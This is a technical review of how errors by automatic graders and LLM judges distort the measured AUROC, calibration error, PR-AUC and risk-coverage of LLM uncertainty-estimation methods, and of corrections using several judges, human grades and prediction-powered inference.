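| Grader's mistake | Confidence above 0.5 | Confidence below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects a correct answer | undeserved penalty | undeserved credit |
| Accepts a wrong answer | undeserved credit | undeserved penalty |

Grading mistakes make a method look worse than it is if they cluster in the penalty cells, but they roughly cancel if they are spread evenly over both kinds of cell. The same principle applies to the pairwise analysis for AUROC, except that there is no fixed dividing line.

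On Llama 8B's trivia answers, ROUGE-L (threshold 0.1) harmed stated confidence by wrongly rejecting a dense cluster of high-confidence answers. GPT-5.4-mini seemed to be the more harmful grader for sequence probability. For perplexity, the answers that Llama 8B wrongly accepted as a judge mostly had high confidence, which gave the method undeserved credit. Many of those that ROUGE-L wrongly accepted had lower confidence, which penalized the method. None of the three graders was the fairest to every method.

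Each plot shows at most a few dozen mistakes, so the plots are most useful for finding out what went wrong with a particular pair of grader and method. They also require human grades for every answer shown, and anyone who has those can compute the human AUROC directly.

### Whether the best methods lose the most

Ilia and Aziz conclude that grading errors distort the results of informative methods the most. The averages above are consistent with this, but several mechanisms could produce the same pattern.

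Shrinkage alone would make the method furthest above 0.5 lose the most, because independent grading errors pull scores toward 0.5. The confidence plots show the same effect. Suppose a good method puts 90% of the correct answers above the cut-off, a poor one puts only 60% there, and a grader rejects ten correct answers at random. For the good method, about nine of the rejected answers lie above the cut-off and wrongly count against it, while one lies below and wrongly counts in its favor, for a net loss of eight. For the poor method, about six count against it and four in its favor, for a net loss of two.

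One can check how far this holds by fitting the shrinkage factor to the best method's loss and then using it to predict the losses of the other two methods. The factor is 0.86 for the good graders and 0.55 for the bad ones.

| Rank with human grades | Good graders, predicted | Good graders, observed | Bad graders, predicted | Bad graders, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (fitted) | 0.74 | (fitted) | 0.65 |
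| Fourth | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Seventh | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.70 |

Shrinkage explains the averages almost perfectly for the good graders, without assuming any special weakness in the good methods. It fails for the bad graders, because independent errors should lower any AUROC above 0.5, but the worst method's AUROC rose from 0.58 to 0.70.

Chance could account for part of that rise. With 100 answers, half of them correct, an AUROC of 0.70 has a standard error of about 0.05. If seven methods all had a true AUROC of 0.70 and their sampling errors were independent, the highest measured score would average about 0.77 and the lowest about 0.63. Regrading the answers would remove some of this chance error, so the highest score would tend to fall and the lowest to rise.

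The gap from 0.78 to 0.58 in the human AUROCs is wider than this. All the methods also score the same answers, so their errors are partly correlated, which reduces the spread due to luck. The methods therefore probably do differ, but the figures for the best and worst are likely to exaggerate the differences. Ilia and Aziz repeated their analysis on random subsets of 20 questions, and the averaged results looked much like the originals. However, every subset came from the same 100 questions, so this check could not remove luck that affected the whole set. A cleaner test would rank the methods on half of the human-graded answers and measure their losses on the other half.

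Under bad graders, the best method's type seems to matter more than the fact that it was best. The table combines the first- and fourth-placed methods from all 12 settings.

| Kind of method | Cases | Cases in which AUROC rose | Average change, bad graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability or perplexity | 9 | 8 | +0.13 |
| All others | 15 | 3 | −0.13 |

In three settings, one of the two probability scores was the best method. Bad graders raised its AUROC by 0.03, 0.11 and 0.15 and left it near the top of the ranking. The best methods still lost 0.12 on average, because of drops in the AUROC of stated confidence, P(True) and semantic confidence. On Llama 8B's answers to ambiguous questions, P(True)'s AUROC fell by 0.37, and it dropped from first place to an average rank of 6.4.

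Answer length is a likely cause. Exact match and the strictest overlap thresholds accept few answers except very short ones, which also have higher sequence probability. Predictive entropy, the worst method in nine of the 12 settings, would benefit too, because it counts how often the samples are identical, and short answers repeat word for word more often than long ones. It gained 0.12 on average in those nine settings. Length may not explain everything, since the largest gain by any of the worst methods was 0.31, for P(True) on the smallest model's trivia answers, where it had been no better than guessing when people graded the answers.

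So the claim accurately describes the averages. With accurate graders, it follows from how any random error affects AUROC. With poor graders, a good method is at risk of being underrated mainly if it relies on something other than token probabilities, and a good method that uses them may be overrated.

### What stayed stable

Janiak and colleagues found that semantic entropy was the least sensitive detector on average across both models and both kinds of prompt. Its average AUROC differed by 0.032 between the two graders, compared with 0.052 for LogDet, the next most stable, and 0.111 for eRank. It ranked first or second under the judge every time. But when Llama had examples in its prompt, semantic entropy's AUROC changed by 0.031, more than that of any of the other five detectors.

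Poor detectors were often easier to identify than good ones. LogDet came last under ROUGE-L with both models and both prompts, and last or second to last under the judge. TokenSAR stayed near the bottom even under the grader most favorable to it. Predictive entropy was an exception, since only the good graders reliably ranked it near the bottom.

A stable AUROC doesn't show that a method works well, since a method with no skill has an expected AUROC of 0.5 under almost any grader. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) graded answers to 790 TruthfulQA questions first by word overlap and then with Llama 3.2 3B as the judge. The share of answers marked correct rose from 25.9% to 54.6%, partly because word overlap had left 36.5% of the answers undecided. Yet the AUROC of token entropy rose only from 0.571 to 0.599, with widely overlapping confidence intervals. Liu interprets this as evidence that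 the signal is robust, but token entropy was close to guessing under both graders, so its AUROC had little room to fall toward 0.5.

The best method also varies when humans grade the answers. In the 12 settings of Ilia and Aziz, five different methods came first. On trivia questions, semantic confidence was the best of the seven methods for both Qwen models and the worst for both Llama models. With 100 answers per setting, some of these reversals are surely due to chance. But when two papers use different models, a change in ranking between them may have nothing to do with their graders, so only experiments that regrade the same answers can isolate the grader's effect.

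## Effects on calibration error and other measures

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, which partly protects it from grading errors. Many papers also report measures that are less protected. Of the 67 papers surveyed by Ilia and Aziz, 26 used expected calibration error and 10 used the Brier score, both of which compare confidence directly with the grades. Twelve used the area under the precision-recall curve, 11 used the area under a curve of accuracy or error against coverage, and 8 used the prediction-rejection ratio.

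### Calibration error and the Brier score

To compute expected calibration error (ECE), the experimenter sorts the answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width. The gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin b counts in proportion to the number of answers there:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between each confidence c and its grade z, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

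Brier = (1/N) · Σ (cᵢ − zᵢ)²

Lower is better for both. A method can have a low ECE without separating right answers from wrong ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a method that gives every answer a confidence equal to the overall accuracy has an ECE of zero.

Suppose 80% of a model's answers are correct, and the grader rejects a quarter of the correct ones and accepts no wrong ones. Measured accuracy is then 60%. The next table compares three estimators, assuming that the grader's errors are independent of the estimators' confidence. The third estimator assigns 95% confidence to half the answers and 65% to the other half, which exactly matches the true accuracy of each half.

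| Estimator | ECE, true → measured | Brier, true → measured | AUROC, true → measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 80% | 0.00 → 0.20 | 0.16 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.50 |
| Always 60% | 0.20 → 0.00 | 0.20 → 0.24 | 0.50 → 0.50 |
| 95% or 65% | 0.00 → 0.20 | 0.14 → 0.27 | 0.73 → 0.62 |

The estimator that always outputs 80% now appears 20 points overconfident, and the one that always outputs 60% appears perfectly calibrated. The third estimator is the best of the three, but it scores worse on both ECE and the Brier score than the constant 60% estimator, whose value is not the true accuracy. AUROC still ranks the third estimator first, because independent grading errors shrink every method's margin over chance by the same factor.

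The difference comes from how grading errors change accuracy. Let b be the share of correct answers that the grader accepts, and a the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, show that if the errors are independent of confidence, then at every confidence level

measured accuracy = a + (b − a) · true accuracy

As long as b is greater than a, groups of answers with higher true accuracy also have higher measured accuracy. But grading errors still change the measured accuracy, while the stated confidence stays the same. Grading more answers doesn't fix this, because the measured accuracy converges to the wrong value.

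If a grader flips 10% of its grades at random, a group of answers that is 95% accurate appears 86% accurate, and a group that is 20% accurate appears 26% accurate. A perfectly calibrated method then looks overconfident on its high-confidence answers and underconfident on its low-confidence ones. Grading errors can also hide miscalibration. If a grader accepts every correct answer and half of the wrong ones, a model that assigns 90% confidence to every answer but is right 80% of the time appears perfectly calibrated.

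### Evidence from language models

Little published work measures how grading errors affect calibration for free-form answers. The closest experiment is in *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026), which compared stated confidence with a token score (the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities) for five models on four datasets. Their usual grader accepts an answer that contains a reference answer or is contained in one. They also tried exact match, which is stricter.

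Kim and Kang compared the two graders on 15 combinations of model and dataset. Exact match lowered accuracy by 0.106 and moved the ECE gap between the two scores by 0.181. The ECE gap moved in favor of the token score in all 15. The AUROC gap moved by only 0.033. For comparison, when Kim and Kang read the token probabilities after the bare question, the gaps between the two scores across all 20 combinations averaged 0.304 for ECE and 0.145 for AUROC.

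The ECE gap can change by more than accuracy does because the token score was mostly too low, while stated confidence tends to be too high. When measured accuracy falls, it gets closer to the token score and further from stated confidence. If every bin followed this pattern, a fall of 0.106 would change the gap by twice that, or 0.212, which is not far from the observed 0.181.

Kim and Kang had no human grades, so their experiment shows how sensitive ECE is to the grader but not which grader gave the better result. Reading the token probabilities after the prompt that had produced the answer, instead of after the bare question, moved the ECE gap by 0.287, more than changing the grader did. Changing the formula for calibration error moved it by at most 0.027.

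Faulty reference answers can have the same effect as a faulty grader. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult benchmark covering many fields. They approved 668 as they stood, corrected 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. The average accuracy of eight leading models was 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the revised benchmark. If a model were overconfident at every confidence level and its confidence did not change, such a rise would lower its ECE by the same amount. Zhai and colleagues also found that models' confidence was strongly associated with errors in the question or reference answer.

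Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) argue in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that researchers should report calibration alongside every benchmark's main result. They consider this easy because most benchmarks already supply a confidence score and a correctness judgment for each answer. For free-form answers, though, a correctness judgment good enough to rank methods may be too biased to measure calibration.

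### Recalibrating on wrong grades

Researchers often adjust a method's confidence to match accuracy on a separate set of graded answers. One common technique, isotonic regression, fits a curve that never falls as the original confidence rises, and it can follow the grades very closely. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026), it reduced the ECE of stated confidence from 0.322 to 0.038 for Olmo-3-7B on TriviaQA.

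A recalibration curve fitted to a biased grader's grades also fits the bias. In the example above, recalibration would lower the correct confidence of 80% to 60%. If the same grader also graded the test answers, the measured ECE would fall from 0.20 to zero while the true ECE rose from zero to 0.20. A system that answers only when its confidence is at least 70% would then refuse every question, although 80% of its answers are correct. AUROC would not show this error, because recalibration leaves the order of the answers unchanged.

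In experiments on partly simulated data, Hanada and Futami found that recalibrating on uncorrected labels can worsen true calibration. They studied binary predictors, motivated by settings such as medical diagnosis, where several people label each case.

*How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) reports a related result for a classifier. The experiment corrupted some of the training labels, along with labels used to fit the temperature, a number that rescales the classifier's confidence. All figures in the table are percentages or percentage points.

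| Labels corrupted at random | Confidence minus accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| none | +6.6 | 7.0 |
| 10% | −4.6 | 6.4 |
| 20% | −12.3 | 13.1 |
| 40% | −24.3 | 24.4 |

With 10% of the labels corrupted, ECE hardly changed, but the classifier went from overconfident to underconfident. ECE ignores the sign of the gap between confidence and accuracy, so it can miss such a change. Each row with corrupted labels comes from a single training run, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of training on wrong labels from the effect of fitting the temperature to them.

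### Precision-recall curves

Suppose a system flags answers as probably wrong when their uncertainty is above a cut-off. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong answers that are flagged. Plotting precision against recall for every cut-off gives the precision-recall curve. The area under this curve (PR-AUC) is 1 for a perfect method.

A method that scores answers at random has an expected AUROC of 0.5 on any dataset, but its PR-AUC is about equal to the share of answers graded wrong. If the grader rejects 90% of the answers, flagging answers at random gives a precision of about 0.9. A stricter grader therefore raises the PR-AUC of every method, including a random one.

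*The Illusion of Progress* reports that switching from ROUGE-L to an LLM judge caused larger drops in PR-AUC than in AUROC "across all methods". The paper's tables don't fully support this, since Mistral's average drops for perplexity and eRank were smaller in PR-AUC than in AUROC. For semantic entropy, however, PR-AUC fell much more than AUROC, as the table shows for Mistral's answers without examples in the prompt. The value for guessing is the share of answers that each grader rejected.

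| Dataset and grader | AUROC | PR-AUC | PR-AUC of guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open, ROUGE-L | 0.836 | 0.956 | 0.922 |
| NQ-Open, judge | 0.729 | 0.725 | 0.610 |
| SQuAD, ROUGE-L | 0.784 | 0.964 | 0.942 |
| SQuAD, judge | 0.701 | 0.819 | 0.747 |
| TriviaQA, ROUGE-L | 0.726 | 0.808 | 0.710 |
| TriviaQA, judge | 0.707 | 0.510 | 0.352 |

On TriviaQA, semantic entropy's AUROC fell by only 0.019 and its PR-AUC by 0.298. The paper lists the PR-AUC drop as 58.3%, again dividing by the lower value. But the PR-AUC of guessing fell by 0.358, so semantic entropy's lead over guessing grew, as it did on the other two datasets. As a share of the distance between guessing and a perfect score, the lead shrank, from 34% to 24% on TriviaQA, so the comparison also depends on how one adjusts for the baseline.

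Some of the other PR-AUC figures are doubtful. On NQ-Open with ROUGE-L grades, Mistral's perplexity has an AUROC of 0.852 but a PR-AUC of 0.664, far below the 0.922 expected from random guessing. The AUROC and PR-AUC can't both be right if wrong answers are the class to detect. Janiak and colleagues may have treated correct answers as that class for some detectors.

Even on a fixed set of answers, independent grading errors can change how methods rank by PR-AUC, because they affect both precision and recall. This is consistent with the simulations described earlier, in which such errors preserved the ranking by AUROC but only approximately preserved the ranking by mean average precision.

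### Risk and coverage

A risk-coverage curve shows the error rate (risk) among the answers a system gives as it answers more of the questions, starting with those it is most confident about. Some papers report the average risk over the whole curve, and others report a single point on it.

If grading errors are independent of confidence, the formula for accuracy gives a similar one for risk:

measured risk = (1 − b) + (b − a) · true risk

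At a fixed coverage, the method with the lower true risk therefore has the lower expected measured risk. The same holds for the average risk over the curve. If two methods have true risks of 5% and 15% at 80% coverage, the grader in the earlier example, which rejects a quarter of the correct answers, would give them measured risks of 29% and 36%.

Comparing methods by their coverage at a fixed risk is much less reliable. This grader marks 25% of correct answers wrong on average, so even a method that gave only correct answers would have an expected measured risk of 25%. If the target risk is 20%, no method can be expected to reach it at any coverage, and good and bad methods look equally poor.

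In an appendix, Ilia and Aziz compared the risk at 80% coverage and the coverage at 20% risk under human and automatic grades, using the trivia answers of all four models. As with AUROC, grading errors generally hurt the measured performance of the better methods more. Independent errors alone would produce some of this pattern. In the example with two methods, measured risk rises by 24 percentage points for the better method and by 21 for the other.

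### Continuous quality scores

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, a 2025 extension of the LM-Polygraph benchmark by Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, uses a grader's score directly as a measure of quality instead of choosing a threshold. They object that thresholds have been chosen arbitrarily and that this makes results from different papers incomparable.

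As a system rejects more and more of its most uncertain answers, the average quality of the rest should rise. Plotting average quality against the share of rejected answers gives a rejection curve. The prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) compares the area A under this curve with the areas for a random order and for an ideal order, which rejects the answers with the lowest quality scores first:

PRR = (A_method − A_random) / (A_ideal − A_random)

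A PRR of 1 is ideal, 0 is no better than random, and a negative value is worse than random. If answers are graded only as correct or wrong, independent grading errors would shrink the numerator by the same factor for every method. The denominator would also be the same for every method, so the expected order of the methods would not change.

Without a threshold, the grade no longer changes abruptly at 0.3 or 0.5, but the grader's bias remains. ROUGE-L still gives "Not Paris" a higher score than "The capital of France is Paris". PRR's ideal order is based on the same scores, so a method that predicts ROUGE-L's mistakes perfectly would have a PRR of 1.

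Vashurin and colleagues therefore relied mainly on AlignScore for question answering. They tested whether the reference follows from the model's answer, so that extra explanation would not count against the answer. For summaries, they kept ROUGE-L as a second measure. Conditional PMI, a method that compares a text's probability with and without its source document, was far better than all the others under ROUGE-L. Under AlignScore, most methods based on token probabilities, including Conditional PMI, were close to random or worse. Vashurin and colleagues suspect that ROUGE-L is a poor measure of summary quality.

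The choice of grader mattered for translation too. No method was clearly best under COMET, a trained measure of translation quality, but methods that use an entailment model to compare sampled answers clearly did best under AlignScore. AlignScore's training also included entailment, so a shared bias could have helped these methods. AlignScore and these methods may instead both capture meaning better, and the benchmark doesn't separate the two explanations.

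The benchmark also tests recalibration with continuous quality scores. Isotonic regression maps each method's uncertainty to an expected AlignScore, and the error is the mean squared difference between the expected and actual AlignScore. If every quality score were 0 or 1, this error would be the Brier score. Recalibration clearly beat simple rescaling for almost every method, but the training targets and the test scores were both AlignScores. A recalibrated confidence of 0.7 therefore predicts an AlignScore of 0.7, which doesn't necessarily mean a 70% chance that the answer is correct.

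## Correcting for grading errors with several judges and human grades

Experimenters who have to use an imperfect grader can reduce the effect of its errors by repeating the evaluation with several LLM judges and averaging the results. They can also have people grade a small sample of the answers and use those grades to correct the rest. Averaging reduces errors that differ from judge to judge, but human grades are needed to reveal a mistake that all the judges make.

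### Averaging over several judges

Ielanskyi and colleagues propose the following procedure for question-answering datasets:

1. Generate the answers and compute every method's uncertainty scores once.
2. Grade all the answers with several judges that differ in model and prompt.
3. Compute each method's AUROC separately under each judge's grades.
4. Average each method's AUROCs over the K judges:

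average AUROC = (1/K) · Σ AUROCₖ

Their judges were Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-V3 models. One prompt asked whether the answer meant the same as the expected answer. The other gave the reference answers as examples and asked whether the answer was correct. The judges replied with little more than a yes or no, so grading all the experiments cost only about $40.

To measure how much a result depends on the choice of judge, they graded each answer 14 times and computed an AUROC from each set of grades. They then drew some of these AUROCs at random, averaged them, and repeated this 100 times. With a single judge, the standard deviation reached 0.04, which gives a 95% range of about ±0.08, larger than many differences between methods. Averaging over four judges roughly halved the standard deviation, and calls beyond about ten reduced it little further.

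Averaging n random draws divides the standard deviation by the square root of n, so 0.04 becomes 0.02 with four judges and 0.013 with ten. Changing the judge's temperature made little difference, while changing the prompt could make a large one, so it makes sense to use different models and prompts across the calls.

Averaging a method's AUROCs across judges makes the result steadier but leaves the pull towards 0.5 in place, while combining the judges' grades before computing the AUROC can reduce it. Suppose three judges each flip 10% of their grades at random, independently of one another, and half the answers are correct. A method with a true AUROC of 0.90 gets 0.82 under each judge, and so also on average. A majority vote of the three judges is wrong on only 2.8% of the answers, and the AUROC under the voted grades is 0.88. However, computing a separate AUROC for each judge shows whether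 a method leads under every judge or only under some.

### Finding faulty questions

The judges' grades also help check the dataset. The entropy of the grades for an answer measures how much the judges disagree, and is highest when they split evenly. Ielanskyi and colleagues inspected the 15 TriviaQA questions with the highest entropy and found obvious labelling problems in most of them. One question asks which Canadian-born actor played an Irishman in *The Eagle Has Landed*, but the accepted answers are mostly names for Sutherland, a district in Scotland. Another asks what kodkods, margays and caracals are, and its reference answer is "(Wild) at", with the "c" missing. A third consists only of the words "A Tale of Two Cities?"

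Disagreement among judges can't reveal an error they all make. If a reference clearly names the wrong person, every judge that follows it will reject the right answer, and the entropy will be zero. Deleting every question with high entropy also removes some sound questions whose answers are hard to grade.

### Errors that all the judges share

Suppose every judge tends to reject long correct answers, and this raises the AUROC of sequence probability by 0.05. Averaging over a hundred such judges would give a precise estimate of the inflated value. The seven judges that Valjakka and colleagues tested shared this kind of bias under the support prompt. Resampling the judges, as Ielanskyi and colleagues did, can't detect a shared error because every draw contains it.

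*Judging LLMs on a Simplex* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) examines when judges can rank language models by accuracy without any human grades. With correct-or-wrong grades, a judge's acceptance rates put the models in the right order if the judge has the same error rates for every model and is more likely to accept a correct answer than a wrong one. But even unlimited questions and more judges would not, in general, be enough to recover the accuracies themselves.

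For uncertainty methods, the corresponding condition is that grading errors are independent of the uncertainty scores. The judges' grades alone don't show whether this condition holds.

### Correcting with estimated error rates

Epidemiologists have long had the same problem with imperfect medical tests. The Rogan–Gladen estimator, from 1978, recovers the true share of positive cases from the measured share. For a grader, let p be the share of answers it accepts, q₁ the share of correct answers it accepts, and q₀ the share of wrong answers it rejects. Then

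true accuracy = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

If a judge with q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.8 accepts 62% of the answers, the true accuracy is 0.42 / 0.7, or 60%. An experimenter could apply the same formula to each confidence bin before computing the calibration error, if the error rates are the same in every bin.

AUROC has an analogous correction, which reverses the shrinkage caused by independent errors:

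true AUROC = 0.5 + (measured AUROC − 0.5) / (PPV + NPV − 1)

With a measured AUROC of 0.70, a PPV of 0.9 and an NPV of 0.8, the true AUROC is 0.5 + 0.20 / 0.7, or about 0.79.

The two rates have to come from human grades, so they are uncertain too. If people check 50 accepted and 50 rejected answers and find these rates, the 95% range for the denominator is about 0.56 to 0.84. The corrected AUROC could then be from 0.74 to 0.86, before counting the sampling error in the 0.70.

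On a single set of answers, this correction can't change which method ranks first, because it multiplies every AUROC's distance from 0.5 by the same factor. It is useful for estimating how good a method is, and for averaging over datasets where grading errors shrink the AUROCs by different amounts. It can't restore a ranking that correlated errors have reversed, and it may widen the misleading gap between methods. In the earlier eight-answer example, the grader rejected the two longest correct answers, so PPV was 1 and NPV was 2/3.

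| Method | True AUROC | Measured | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.50 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Semantic score | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.88 |

The correction turns a useless method into an apparently perfect one.

### Error rates by length or by score

If the grader's errors depend on length, the experimenter can estimate PPV and NPV separately for short and long answers. Suppose the denominator is 0.85 for short answers and 0.50 for long ones, and a method has a measured AUROC of 0.70 within each group. The corrected values are 0.74 and 0.90. This correction works well with length matching, which compares answers of similar length. An ordinary AUROC also compares short answers with long ones, so correcting it would require reconstructing the score distributions of correct and wrong answers in each group.

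Separate rates help only where the grader still provides some information about which answers are correct. In the eight-answer example, the grader rejects every long answer, so no formula can determine which of them are correct, and people would have to grade them.

Grading errors can also depend on the uncertainty score for reasons other than length. Estimating how often the grader is right at each level of the score would account for any such dependence, but the estimates would apply to only one method and require many human grades. With ten levels of the score and separate rates for accepted and rejected answers, 100 human grades leave an average of five for each rate.

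*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) addresses this shortage for failure rates. The method estimates the failure rate and the judge's two error rates together, using the human-graded sample to limit the error rates to a plausible range. This adds a small bias but reduces random variation. The method lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods that treat all answers alike. A version with separate error rates for different levels of the judge's confidence lowered it by up to about 30% relative to the strongest alternative. The gains were largest when there were few human grades.

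Reusing a judge's error rates from another language model's answers is riskier. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examined Youden's J, the denominator of the Rogan–Gladen formula. The formula divides any mismatch in the error rates by J, so with J = 0.1, an error of 0.02 in the numerator becomes an error of 0.20 in the estimated accuracy. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 on answers from Qwen2.5 7B. In this subject, a comparison using shared error rates confidently favored the less accurate model.

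Two uncertainty methods scored on the same answers can share one set of error rates, but two language models need separate ones. Separate rates are especially important for the AUROC correction, because PPV and NPV also depend on the model's accuracy.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference uses the human grades to measure the judge's average error directly. The version in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) estimates an average as

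estimate = λ · (judge's average on the remaining answers) + average of (human grade − λ · judge's grade) on the sample

The weight λ controls how much the estimate relies on the judge. With λ = 0, only the human grades count. Suppose λ is 1 and the judge accepts 55% of 5,000 answers. On a random sample of 200 other answers, people accept 60% and the judge accepts 54%. The judge is 6 points too strict on the sample, so the estimated accuracy is 61%. For any fixed λ, the estimate is unbiased even if the judge is biased, because the sample measures the judge's bias whatever its cause. With the best λ, the estimate is at least as precise as one based on the human grades alone.

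By contrast, *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), which introduced the method, found that confidence intervals computed as if the predictions were true labels missed the correct value in every application it presented.

How much the judge helps depends on the correlation ρ between its grades and the human ones. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, give the variance at the best λ. With n human grades and N further judge grades, it equals

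(variance with n human grades alone) · (1 − ρ² · N / (N + n))

A large number of judge grades is therefore worth as much as multiplying the number of human grades by 1 / (1 − ρ²).

The next table compares this with a correction based on estimated error rates, for which *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives a variance formula. It shows the standard error of an estimated failure rate of 25%, with 100 human grades and 10,000 judge grades. The judge is equally accurate on correct and wrong answers.

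| Judge's accuracy | Error rates known exactly | Error rates estimated from the 100 grades | Prediction-powered inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.005 | 0.025 | 0.021 |
| 90% | 0.006 | 0.038 | 0.029 |
| 80% | 0.008 | 0.067 | 0.036 |

The 100 human grades alone give a standard error of 0.043, so correcting the grades of an 80% accurate judge is worse than ignoring the judge. Feng and colleagues test whether a failure rate is below a safety limit, and derive exact conditions for when a judge helps in that test. In their simulations, every practical method did worse than one given the exact error rates, a shortfall they call the "Oracle Gap".

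Dorner and colleagues also proved that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no unbiased correction can reduce the number of human grades needed by more than half. In their experiments on the benchmarks MMLU and MT-Bench, larger reductions were rare and occurred only when leading models judged much weaker ones.

A judge that sees a reference answer can be more accurate than the model that wrote the answers, so the limit may not apply to it. But the savings in human grading can still be modest. In the study by Valjakka and colleagues, 55% of the 900 answers were correct. With the factual prompt, GPT-5.4 agreed with the human grader on 86% of the 900. The error counts imply a ρ² of 0.53, so its grades could replace slightly more than half of the human ones. With the support prompt, ρ² was 0.11, so its grades could replace only 11%.

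Even in a large evaluation, a model's grades can add little when they correlate weakly with human grades. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), language models' preferences between pairs of responses correlated only weakly with people's, and the standard method with a tuned λ was only marginally better than using human labels alone. The paper's own method did considerably better by first learning which comparisons the model and people tend to agree on.

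### Extending the correction to AUROC

The papers above estimate averages, such as an accuracy or a failure rate. AUROC is harder because it depends on pairs of answers. In its simplest form, the same idea gives

corrected AUROC = judge AUROC on all answers + (human AUROC − judge AUROC on the human-graded sample)

Suppose sequence probability has an AUROC of 0.83 when the judge grades all answers. On a random sample, its AUROC is 0.81 with the judge's grades and 0.71 with human grades. Subtracting this difference of 0.10 from 0.83 gives a corrected value of 0.73. Unlike the correction with PPV and NPV, this correction doesn't assume independent errors, and it can change the order of the methods because each method gets its own adjustment.

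Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference*, give the theory for averages over pairs or larger groups, and name AUROC as an example. They compute the statistic from predicted labels for all pairs, then add a correction from the pairs in which both items have true labels. Strictly, AUROC is a ratio of two such averages. The denominator counts the pairs with one correct and one wrong answer, and the numerator counts those pairs that are in the right order. An experimenter could correct each average and then divide.

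Their theory also covers which answers people should grade. For an ordinary average, the best candidates are the answers on which the judge is most likely to be wrong. For a pairwise statistic, it also matters how much a wrong grade would change the result. Let F₁(u) and F₀(u) be the shares of correct and wrong answers with uncertainty below u. If half the answers are correct, changing the grade of an answer with uncertainty u shifts the AUROC roughly in proportion to

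1 − F₀(u) − F₁(u)

This is close to 1 for the most certain answers, close to −1 for the least certain, and zero somewhere in between. Human graders should therefore concentrate on doubtful grades at the two ends of the scale. The ends contain different answers for different methods, so a comparison of several methods needs a compromise.

Whatever the rule, the experimenter must know each answer's probability of selection and give more weight to answers that were unlikely to be chosen. If people just grade whatever looks suspicious, the correction will be biased. Wang and colleagues also select partly at random, so that no answer's probability of selection is close to zero. Most methods of this kind also assume that earlier grades don't influence which items people grade next. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) removes this assumption for rankings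 of language models.

### Validating the judge inside the comparison

Judges with similar F1 can distort the same comparison differently, so Ilia and Aziz recommend computing the AUROCs with both human and automatic grades and checking whether the results agree.

A judge passes this test only for the dataset, language model, uncertainty methods and statistic tested. Ilia and Aziz therefore call it a gamble to use a judge from a published paper in a different setting. Human grades are easier to reuse. Each grade applies to a particular answer, so the AUROC of a new uncertainty method can be computed on the same answers without further grading, though answers from another language model need new grades.

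Ilia and Aziz found that a small number of human grades was enough to tell good judges from bad ones, and they suggest reporting an interval for each judge's F1 to show its uncertainty. Telling two uncertainty methods apart can take many more grades. In a check on random subsets of their questions, Ilia and Aziz counted methods as tied if their AUROCs differed by no more than 0.025.

### How many human grades a small gap needs

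Suppose two methods have true AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.77, and half the answers are correct. The experimenter wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The number of human grades is then

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · V / 0.03²

where V/n is the variance of the difference between the two AUROCs. A standard approximation gives variances of about 0.196/n and 0.220/n for the individual AUROCs. Both methods score the same answers, so their AUROCs tend to rise and fall together from one sample to the next. If r is the correlation between them,

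V = 0.196 + 0.220 − 2r · √(0.196 · 0.220)

| Correlation r | Human grades needed | Chance that 100 grades put the better method first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,600 | 68% |
| 0.5 | 1,800 | 74% |
| 0.8 | 730 | 85% |
| 0.9 | 370 | 93% |

Similar methods, such as two versions of semantic entropy, are probably highly correlated, which makes a small gap between them easier to detect. Comparing methods that work in different ways may require thousands of grades. If only a tenth of the answers are correct, the number of grades needed is nearly three times that in the table, because there are few correct answers to compare with the wrong ones.

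A pilot sample can replace the guess about r. The experimenter resamples the human-graded answers many times, recomputes both AUROCs each time, and takes the standard deviation s of the difference. If the pilot has m answers, the full study needs about

n = m · (2.8 · s / 0.03)²

With 100 pilot answers and s = 0.046, this gives about 1,800.

A judge could reduce the number of human grades needed. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives sample-size formulas for studies that combine human and automatic labels, and warns that treating the automatic labels as correct leads researchers to plan samples that are too small. If the reduction from using GPT-5.4 with the factual prompt carried over to AUROC, 1,800 human grades would fall to about 860, plus many more automatic ones. But the reduction for an AUROC gap depends on how well the judge's grades predict each answer's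 effect on the gap, so the pilot should measure both that and how often the judge agrees with people.

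## Tests whose answers can be checked exactly

Human grades can correct a faulty grader, but telling two similar methods apart may take thousands of human grades. Experimenters can avoid this problem by choosing tasks in which a program can determine the right label. Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend this in addition to averaging over judges, and they ran four such tests.

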